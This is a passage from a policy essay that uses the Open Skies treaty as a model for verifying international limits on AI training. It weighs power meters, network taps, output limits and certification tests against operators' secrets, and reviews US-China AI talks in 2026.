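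Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) likewise argues that the chillers of a very large site are hard to hide. But Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, even though Amazon makes no attempt at concealment. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

The largest models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Wasil and colleagues. The first building at Horinger is modest, with an estimated 42 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 19,000 H100s. At the peak speed that Epoch AI uses for such comparisons, it could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days, or in nine days at a third of that speed. A limit at that number of operations would therefore apply to buildings smaller than those the satellite study was designed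 to identify.

### Which commitments could flights help to check?

Flights would be most useful for checking sites that a government had declared. Observers could compare the halls, coolers, generators and substations with the government's list, and both governments would have the same pictures. Flights could also expose a large exaggeration or understatement of a site's size. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at a site that supposedly had a gigawatt of capacity. Even if the true cooling capacity had been twice the estimate, it would have been well short of the claim.

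A cap on a site's size would need a wide margin for error. Suppose an agreement limited each site to 100 megawatts of IT power. If estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, an estimate of 140 megawatts would still leave about a 10 per cent chance that the site was within the limit. An inspector could use that estimate to justify a visit or demand an explanation, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a violation.

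A freeze on construction suits overhead pictures better, because observers only have to see that something has changed. Data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to completion, so flights a few months apart would normally catch a new one well before it opened. A builder could move faster by converting an existing building. According to SemiAnalysis, xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling there within six months. A freeze on new buildings alone would not have covered this, so the rule would also have to include new chillers, generators and substations. Overhead pictures would still not reveal an operator replacing old chips with more efficient ones that used the same power.

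A promise to switch off a site would be hard to check from occasional flights, because the operator could restart the chips after the aircraft left. A promise to dismantle the cooling would be easier to check, because a government that removed every cooler from a large site would have to bring in replacements in full view before running it again. By February 2026, Epoch AI had recorded that xAI had disconnected or removed all the air-cooled chillers at the first Colossus site, although large cooling towers had replaced them.

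Flights could do much less to enforce a limit on training. The first group of chips at Colossus 2 had the capacity of 278,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in about five hours at peak speed. A photograph could therefore show that a site was capable of breaking such a limit, but so is almost any large AI data centre. Flights would also be a poor way to prove that a country had no undeclared sites. Even the longest flight covers only a small part of a large country, and a small data centre could look like an ordinary office or warehouse from the air.

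## How could limits on detail work inside a data centre?

Open Skies could limit detail mostly by setting one number per sensor, because cameras, heat scanners and radars all record how things are arranged on the ground. Inside a data centre, an agreement could also limit detail in other ways, by setting how often a meter takes a reading, how many chips each reading covers, how many different results a monitoring device may give, and how much data may leave the site.

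| What the limit sets | Example in a data centre | Closest Open Skies rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time between readings | A power meter gives one average every five minutes | No circling, and normally one flight in 96 hours |
| Chips covered by one reading | One power meter serves a whole building | 30-centimetre resolution |
| Number of possible results | A device examines chip records and reports only "training", "not training" or "unclear" | Black and white film |
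| Data leaving the site | All the network monitors together may send out 1,000 bits a second | Flight quotas and maximum distances |

Several experiments from 2026 help to show whether any setting could expose a forbidden training run and still protect the operator's secrets.

### How often should a power meter take a reading?

Training a large model consists of repeated steps. In each step, the chips draw high power while they compute, then less while they exchange results. A step often takes about a second, so the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. When chips process users' requests instead, the mix of requests changes constantly, which usually blurs any such rhythm.

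Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on a data centre's power supply and varied its speed. They set the alarm to go off wrongly in one per cent of five-minute observations.

| Meter setting | Training detected |
|---|---|
| 2 or more readings a second | Nearly always |
| 1 reading a second | 33% |
| 1 reading every two seconds | No better than chance |
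| 20 readings a second, each averaged over half a second | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over one second | 32% |

A one-second average covers roughly one whole cycle, so the highs and lows cancel out. An agreement would therefore have to specify the averaging time as well as the number of readings.

It would also have to specify how the meter treats faster changes. Two readings a second are too few to follow a cycle that repeats more than once a second, yet the simulated meter still detected such cycles, because fast swings look like slower ones when sampled too rarely. With a sharp filter to remove the fast swings, the meter would have needed about 3.4 readings a second to cover the same range. A limit of two readings a second is therefore incomplete, as the 30-centimetre limit was before the parties agreed what to measure.

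Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested much finer measurements on a real chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second, making 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their software told training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Keeping only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, hardly reduced the accuracy.

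*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training from only one set of readings a second. It uses nine measurements that Nvidia chips already make, including power, temperature and memory use. Across nine chip models, the software separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the most difficult disguised work. The software also depends on the chip's own readings, which an operator could falsify unless special hardware prevented it.

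One reading a second worked well in Rahman and Tajdari's test but badly in the simulated data centre. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but Rahman and Tajdari had nine measurements from each chip, while the simulated meter had one for the whole site. A limit on how often a meter takes readings means little until the parties also agree what it measures and how many chips it covers.

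Rahman and Tajdari describe their data as preserving privacy because it contains no weights, code or training data, but an analyst may still be able to infer secrets from the measurements. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites earlier work in which some researchers recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic field, and others from power and energy counters.

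The same paper examines the coarsest power data, a single total for the whole period, much like an electricity bill. The operator declares what its chips did, and the inspector checks whether the total fits. For Nvidia's A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the total could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. This is a worst case, but in a trial the researchers hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity without changing the total energy. A single total would therefore reveal very little about a model, but it would also be poor evidence that nobody had trained one.

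### One meter for many chips

A meter that covers a whole building can hide what each chip is doing and still detect a large training run, because the chips in a run speed up and slow down together. If 10,000 chips move in step, their combined swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If they fluctuate independently, many of the ups and downs cancel, and the combined swing is only about 100 times that of one chip (the square root of 10,000). With more chips, the shared rhythm stands out more and increasingly masks their separate activity.

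This is probably the closest parallel in AI monitoring to the difference in size between a tank and its antenna. In the simulation, the meter still detected a training run that accounted for only a fifth of the AI power use behind it.

However, a power record that shows someone is training a model also gives some hints about how they are doing it, because the speed of the rhythm depends on the size of the model, how much data each step processes, and how the operator divides the work between chips. The operator's secrets would be safer if a device on the site analysed the record and released only the result.

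The simulation also has weaknesses as evidence. Its model of training power comes from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and had no recordings from a real facility to check it against. Other jobs with a regular cycle could trigger false alarms, and energy storage between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. The most effective disguise they tested was deliberately irregular training, which escaped detection in 13 per cent of simulated day-long runs. In a small real training experiment, however, it required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

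### Counting network traffic without reading it

Training also requires much more communication between machines than answering users does. Copies of a model that train together must keep exchanging what they have learned, while copies that answer users can work separately. A counter can measure how much data passes along a cable without recording the data itself.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two machines with two A100 chips each, taking a reading every 15 seconds and averaging the readings over five minutes. In one comparison, training sent about a gigabyte a second between the machines and inference about 10 kilobytes, a 100,000-fold difference. That gap was large enough for a five-minute average to tell the two apart, whereas the power meter needed averages of half a second or less.

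One proposal would limit traffic on the link to about one megabyte a second. If the hardware enforced it, this limit would make large training runs impractically slow and easier to detect. The inspector would propose a default figure, and an operator whose services needed more traffic could negotiate a higher one.

Finding one figure that suits every site would be difficult. Generating images produced peaks of 700 kilobytes a second, close to the limit, and loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip machine serving a large language model would need about 1.4 megabytes a second. The limit would therefore have to vary with the equipment, as the treaty's minimum flight height varied with the camera.

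Better training methods could also weaken the limit. In their test, an existing method that communicates less often cut traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They conclude that the limit still worked against this method, but methods that cut traffic further are the main threat to their approach.

### Few categories can still reveal a lot

Limiting the number of possible results may not protect secrets if the device gives a result very often. Many large language models contain groups of small networks called experts. The model selects which experts to use for each piece of text, usually a word or part of one. A record of these choices lists only expert numbers, not the text itself.

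Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) warn in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that someone could use such records to recover users' private prompts. This is possible because the records can hold more than enough information to identify the text. For example, if a model has 32 layers and picks one of 64 experts in each, each choice takes six bits to record, so each piece of text leaves a record of 192 bits. Identifying that piece in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17 bits.

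*When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) examines a different secret, whether a particular text was in the model's training data. It compares exact probabilities for each expert with a simpler record of which experts the model used, and finds that the simpler record revealed about as much. Some information also leaked when an attacker had only a small part of the detailed data.

An agreement would have to limit both how many categories a device can report and how often it reports. A device that reports one of four results each hour for a whole building releases at most 48 bits a day, but it could release millions if it reported a result for every piece of text.

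### Designs that record a lot and release little

Open Skies limited the detail that cameras could record. The best-known designs for AI monitoring would instead limit what the inspector receives, while letting devices examine detailed data on the operator's site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks on large-scale AI work. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. One uses security features built into the chips. The other two use separate devices that operators could add to existing data centres.

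Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can check it against the work the operator declared. Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power. To use them, inspectors would repeat a sample of the declared work on a small group of secure computers, called a trusted cluster, and then check whether all the declared work accounted for the sensors' measurements. A large difference could point to hidden work.

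If inspectors could repeat the declared work on an A100 and measure the energy it used, the calculated amount of hidden work they could not rule out would fall from 1.16 times the chip's capacity to 0.34 times. With further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the power an idle chip uses, it would fall to 0.059 times. But inspectors would also need to know how fast the operator's chip was running, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no current method can establish this reliably.

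Baker and colleagues expect that operators could bypass the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The strongest taps would require new hardware beside the chips, and the sensor method has unsolved technical problems.

About 40 researchers and representatives of companies and other organisations discussed a more specific plan at a workshop in Berkeley. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that they largely agreed on a basic system. It would combine devices added to the data centre with a verification cluster whose output is limited.

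Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, explains how such a system might work:

1. Taps on the network cables turn the traffic into hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing even one bit of the data changes its hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to recover the data.
2. The inspector receives the hashes. The operator keeps the data and writes a list of the work that produced it.
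3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into a secure cluster on its own site.
4. The cluster checks that the data match the hashes, repeats the computation, and tests whether the work followed the rules.
5. The inspector receives a short result in an agreed form. If there is a problem, the result can identify the hashes concerned without revealing the data.

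Hashes prevent the operator from changing its records later without detection, because altered data would no longer match the hashes. But they do not hide data that an inspector can guess, because the inspector can hash the guess and check for a match.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because the verification cluster would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and would release a result only if all three agreed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the tap that doesn't require this trust either. A glass splitter in the cable lets the operator see every bit that goes to the inspector, recalculate the hashes and check that the device has sent nothing else.

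Open Skies gave both sides the finished digital images, whereas here the data stay with the operator. This is safer for the operator, but the inspector has to rely on a result instead of examining the data. The monitoring equipment also handles far more sensitive material than an Open Skies camera did.

Cankaya wants detailed evidence because inspectors cannot check every rule using coarse totals. The total amount of training does not show whether an operator used an approved model, or whether it used the model for a forbidden purpose. But if an agreement only limited large training runs, power and traffic measurements might be enough without anyone collecting users' prompts.

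### What would an output limit protect?

An output limit protects the operator if a monitoring device turns out to be malicious. Suppose the device has access to a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The model takes up eight trillion bits, so a device limited to 1,000 bits a second would need about 254 years to send it off the site.

A description of a training method could be far shorter. Ten thousand bits hold 1,250 characters of ordinary text, or roughly 200 words, and could leave the data centre in ten seconds at 1,000 bits per second.

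| Limit for the whole site | Time to send the model | Time to send the description |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits a day | About 456 million years | 208 days |
| 1,000 bits a second | 254 years | 10 seconds |
| 1 million bits a second | 93 days | One hundredth of a second |
| 8 million bits a second | 11.6 days | About one thousandth of a second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limiting traffic between machines to one megabyte (eight million bits) a second. That limit could make large-scale training impractical, but if it were applied to data leaving the site, it would allow an entire model to be sent out in less than two weeks. Traffic between machines and data leaving the site would therefore need separate limits.

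An output limit also has to apply to the combined output of all the devices. If 10,000 devices could each send 1,000 bits a second, they could split the model between them and send all of it in just over nine days.

The limit would rule out sending raw measurements from every chip. A single probe that takes 200,000 readings a second, at 16 bits each, produces 3.2 million bits a second, so devices on the site would have to analyse the readings and send out only the results. Hashes are smaller, but a common type is 256 bits long. A site limited to 1,000 bits a second could send fewer than four of these each second, so each hash would have to cover a large batch of traffic.

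Even a very low limit does little to protect a valuable fact that fits into a few bits. One bit can reveal whether a company uses a particular training method. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from more than a million, so inspectors who could choose their own questions could learn a lot from short replies. The parties would have to agree on the questions as well as the length of the answers.

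A device could also send information without using the permitted message. Cankaya points out that it could deliberately produce a wrong result, which would block the release and signal one bit. The timing of a result could also carry information. Cankaya therefore suggests limiting the number of faults and using a gateway that sends results in batches or at random times, and warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits from the verification cluster could matter. An output limit can make stealing a model's weights impractically slow, but keeping ideas secret also requires tight control of what each message means.

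### What would replace the bar target and the minimum height?

Inspectors at a data centre could use agreed test workloads in place of the painted bars. Both sides would watch as the operator used its chips to train a model, answer questions with a model and run other heavy computing jobs, and would record which jobs the monitoring device flagged.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a similar approach on one H200 chip. Software learned from recordings of declared work (idling, reading prompts and generating answers), then flagged anything different. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the test gives little evidence of how many false alarms a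 busy data centre would produce.

The recordings had to cover several days, because software that learned from a few minutes of one day's work wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. Someone also had to verify the recordings. If the operator secretly trained a model during them, the software could learn to accept training and not flag it. Kimpson compares this to nuclear inspections that match warheads against a reference warhead, where inspectors must first establish that the reference is genuine.

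Inspectors could check the device later by asking for a known training job to be run, much as either side could ask an Open Skies crew to fly over a test target during a mission. The test jobs would have to be about as hard to recognise as the cheating that inspectors feared, because an easy test would mislead them. In one of Kimpson's experiments, the software still detected over 99 per cent of ordinary training when it could no longer detect training mixed with other work. A bar target with strong contrast could mislead inspectors in the same way.

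For each type of meter, the parties could then use the results to set the shortest averaging time and the smallest number of chips it could cover. These limits would serve the same purpose as the minimum height. The parties would also need to set a maximum averaging time, so that the meter remained useful to the inspector. In the simulation, that maximum was about half a second for a meter covering a whole building.

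The minimum is harder to set, because these experiments measure how well a meter detects training but not how much secret information it reveals. The parties could have specialists try to recover known facts from the meter's data, such as the number of layers in a model or the words of a prompt, and make the data coarser until the specialists failed. Better analysis might still recover secrets later, as American officials feared would happen with Russia's digital pictures.

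The parties would have to repeat the tests for new equipment and new kinds of work. Rahman and Tajdari's software was over 90 per cent accurate when they trained it on data from one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another. When they trained it on data from consumer chips, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent. Kimpson also tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on the new recordings. One wrongly classed all the prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time, but missed one of the hidden training runs completely.

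Simple devices would be easier for both sides to inspect together. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommends taps that only collect evidence and leave the complicated analysis to the verification cluster. The splitter that lets both sides see the same data can be as basic as two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The working paper on the whole system adds that both sides should be able to remove such parts at short notice and take them to a laboratory. Chips are much harder to inspect because a manufacturer could hide a change that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to find.

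The parties would also have to publish error rates, because even a low rate produces many errors across a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of work that was not training. At that rate, a single check of 100,000 chips doing permitted work would produce about 3,060 false alarms. A building-level meter that is wrong in one per cent of five-minute observations would produce about three false alarms a day.

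Combining many observations helps limit false alarms. When Kimpson and colleagues required evidence to build up over time before an alarm went off, they got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. False alarms might be more common in practice, because an unusual but permitted job could run for weeks and affect every observation.

An alarm would still not prove that the operator had broken the agreement, because a faulty chip or an undeclared but harmless job could also cause one. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, but that dismissing every alarm as a fault would make it safer for an operator to cheat. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to find the common causes of false alarms before the system is used, and to agree in advance how much more the operator must disclose after each unexplained alarm.

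## Would secretive states accept AI monitoring with limited detail?

No government has agreed to let a rival monitor its AI data centres, so nobody knows whether limits on detail would persuade a secretive state to accept monitoring. Researchers have drafted several inspection schemes that give an idea of what a government would have to accept.

### What would inspectors ask for?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make the most demanding proposal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and required approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Governments would find existing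 AI chips, track new ones as they are made, and monitor how operators use them. They would also ban some research into better AI methods. To find hidden chips, they would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which a government can demand when it suspects a breach. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

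*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, presents a different scheme. The paper, published in 2026 by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. When a treaty had only two parties, they inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring far more often.

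The Uppsala proposal would create a new international inspectorate to collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and to visit the largest sites routinely. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments have rarely been willing to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. Open Skies avoided that problem by giving each state a quota of flights it could use without accusing anyone. The proposal leaves open how much access inspectors should have.

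*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives more attention to secrecy. It proposes putting special verification hardware in data centres and building a second data centre that both sides have checked. Computers in the second data centre would test an operator's records and reveal only the results.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on the 1987 missile treaty and on the bodies that deal with chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and nuclear tests, but do not mention Open Skies. Harack and colleagues also use the missile treaty as the Cold War example in their summary, and Scher and colleagues outline their agreement without mentioning Open Skies. Yet Open Skies is a useful exception to the pattern in the Uppsala data. It had more than 30 members and no inspectorate, and members' own crews did the observing. This worked for almost twenty years,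 although a single member could block a whole year's flights.

### The argument for acceptance

The argument that limits on detail would make AI monitoring acceptable depends on five premises:

1. States refuse monitoring mainly because it would reveal more than whether they are complying.
2. Some level of detail shows compliance and still protects their secrets.
3. Both sides can measure that level and certify equipment that keeps to it.
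4. The level will still protect secrets as analysis improves.
5. Each side gains enough from watching the other to put up with being watched.

The argument works only if all five are true. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the rest, the chance of that would be about one in three.

### What are states afraid of revealing?

Fear of exposure is one reason for refusing monitoring. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that states fear others will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and that companies fear competitors will learn the insights behind their success. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes the openness it needs to prove its compliance would make it less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

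A government may object more to the rule itself than to being inspected. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government that does not want a limit on training has no reason to let inspectors check compliance with one, however little they would see.

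Sometimes the information inspectors need is what a state wants to keep secret. To check a cap on training, they have to know roughly how many chips a country has. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Outsiders can only estimate how many chips China has, with a wide margin of error. With an accurate count, Washington could see how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. Eisenhower's proposal would similarly have exposed the locations of Soviet air bases.

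The two sides could reduce this exposure by giving their lists of chips to a computer that both had checked, which would report only whether each total was below an agreed ceiling. Inspectors would still have to visit some sites to verify the lists, and they would learn a good deal by counting the chips there.

### Can coarse data protect an idea?

A photograph can show that a tank is in a depot without showing how its gun works. Even someone with the complete drawings would need a factory to build one. An advance in AI, by contrast, may fit into a few sentences. For example, a developer can improve a model's reasoning by training it on problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarding correct answers. That method is now widely known, but the first company to find it would have had good reason to keep it from its rivals, who already had the chips to use it.

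METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows this difficulty in practice. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic gave it measurements from training, test scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

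Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR had kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least knew what was missing.

METR's report on Anthropic supports both sides of the argument. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and did so while the details stayed secret, but nobody outside could check them properly. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day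 in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

A confidential copy of the evidence might satisfy a parliamentary committee, which does not build AI models. It would not work between rivals, because the evidence must be kept from the rival. A rival government would also be unlikely to rely on an evaluator the other side chose.

But METR had a harder question to answer than most inspectors would, because it had to look at how Anthropic did its research to explain why that research had sped up. An inspector checking a cap on training needs to know only how much computing took place, which is a large physical quantity that coarse measurements can sometimes reveal. Monitoring with limited detail is therefore plausible for caps on training, but it would work poorly for MIRI's proposed ban on some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers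 to check that ban, and the people who could say whether a company was doing forbidden research would also know its methods.

Harack would have a computer examine the private data instead of human inspectors, as in Cankaya's verification cluster. Inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it will keep only what it needs. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this approach. Harack thinks the protection built into today's chips is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not intend it to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

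In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper suggest starting with open-weight models, where there is less to hide. Anyone can download the weights, so researchers in either country can test these models without special equipment or trust in the other government. This is a sensible place to begin, but it covers only released models and cannot reveal a secret training run.

### Could both sides certify the equipment?

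Open Skies experts agreed on a camera's sharpness by looking at painted bars, but Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing. They think governments could do so after five years of serious effort. Their estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Those assumptions make their optimism more credible, but five years is a long wait when one leading company's rate of improvement has roughly doubled.

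Painted bars also had the advantage that the crew could see them without doing any harm. Some AI tests, however, lose their value if the operator knows what is in them. Harack points out that a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons might itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that an operator who knew the questions could train the model to pass. Harack proposes a neutral data centre, overseen by both sides, that would hide the operator's data from the inspector and the inspector's tests from the operator.

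The operator would then have to accept questions it could not read. This would be hard to accept, because a hostile inspector could design a question to extract a secret. A cap on training largely avoids this problem, because the jobs used to test the equipment need not be secret.

Certification also needs skilled people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford competitive salaries, since 100 inspectors on a million dollars each would cost $100 million a year. Inspectors' later jobs are a bigger worry. The chemical weapons organisation limits its staff to seven years of service, and an AI inspector forced out by a similar rule might well join a company, knowing how its competitors worked.

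### Would the limit last?

Inspection rules written for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely work, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, but AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. As methods improve, developers can train an equally capable model with less computing power. Governments would then have to lower the cap on computing power to prevent the same danger, and inspectors would need more detailed data to detect smaller training runs.

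MIRI's thresholds are already low enough to cause this difficulty. The first building at Huawei's Horinger site could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours at peak speed. The threshold for monitoring is a hundred times lower, at 10²² operations. One server with eight H100s could reach it in about three weeks, even at a third of its peak speed, and the building has the computing capacity of more than 2,000 such servers. Inspectors would be very unlikely to detect a single server with a power meter for the whole building. They would need data from individual servers or chips, which reveal much more about the operator's work.

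But AI secrets also lose value quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. At that pace, a training method that leaked after two years would usually be worth little to a rival. Users' private requests and military work stay sensitive longer, so the parties would still have to delete detailed records, as Open Skies specialists did with raw digital images.

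The parties would also need to revise the rules quickly. Open Skies members took four years to agree on rules for digital cameras, and any of them could have blocked the result. Scher and colleagues would give control to an executive council initially made up of only the United States and China. Fewer governments would have to agree, although either could presumably still refuse a change.

### Would each side gain enough?

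Washington has an interest in seeing more of China's AI work. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that even talks on AI safety offer valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Such public statements give Chinese officials a reason to disclose less.

The two countries would also expose different things. Chinese developers release the weights of almost all their models, while the leading American companies keep theirs secret and so have more to lose from a leak. China would reveal how short it is of advanced chips. Each government could reasonably think it was giving up more than it received, and Russia left Open Skies when it reached that conclusion.

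Secretive states might care more about the limits an agreement places on AI development than about anything inspectors would see. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead. China would probably reject a freeze that kept it behind, but it would be hard to win support in Washington for one that let China catch up.

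Monitoring could still be worthwhile for both governments if each feared the other's secret training runs more than it valued the freedom to carry out its own. Nothing they have agreed to so far suggests that they do.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later that year, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

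MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said it would cover ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

The first session took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to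 add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

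Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Analysts think the restrictions could strain a fragile truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

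None of these announcements would let either country inspect or monitor the other's data centres. The agreement on military decisions would also be among the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort, partly because armed forces would not want inspectors examining their weapons.

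### Should the talks stay modest?

MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from both governments to meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and reducing a few technical risks, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. These talks would avoid arms control, and neither government would make its own precautions depend on the other's. They base this approach on the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which each side made because it already thought such control was a good idea. They would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and limits on open-source models off the agenda, because any of these could turn an exchange of information into a bargain.

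Others want to go further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would limit China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to use the September talks to discuss slowing the most advanced AI development.

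The modest approach, exchanging best practices, is closest to what both governments have accepted, and it doesn't require either to expose secrets to a rival it distrusts. But it covers only precautions that each country would take anyway. A government that would slow down only if its rival did the same needs a way to check, which this approach doesn't provide.

Such talks could still make it easier to agree later on how to test a power meter, because experts would already have compared their methods for testing models. The Open Skies signatories learned from their trial flights in a similar way. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. Their paper shows that researchers from both countries are willing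 to work on verification together, although their governments have not yet included it in their public agenda.
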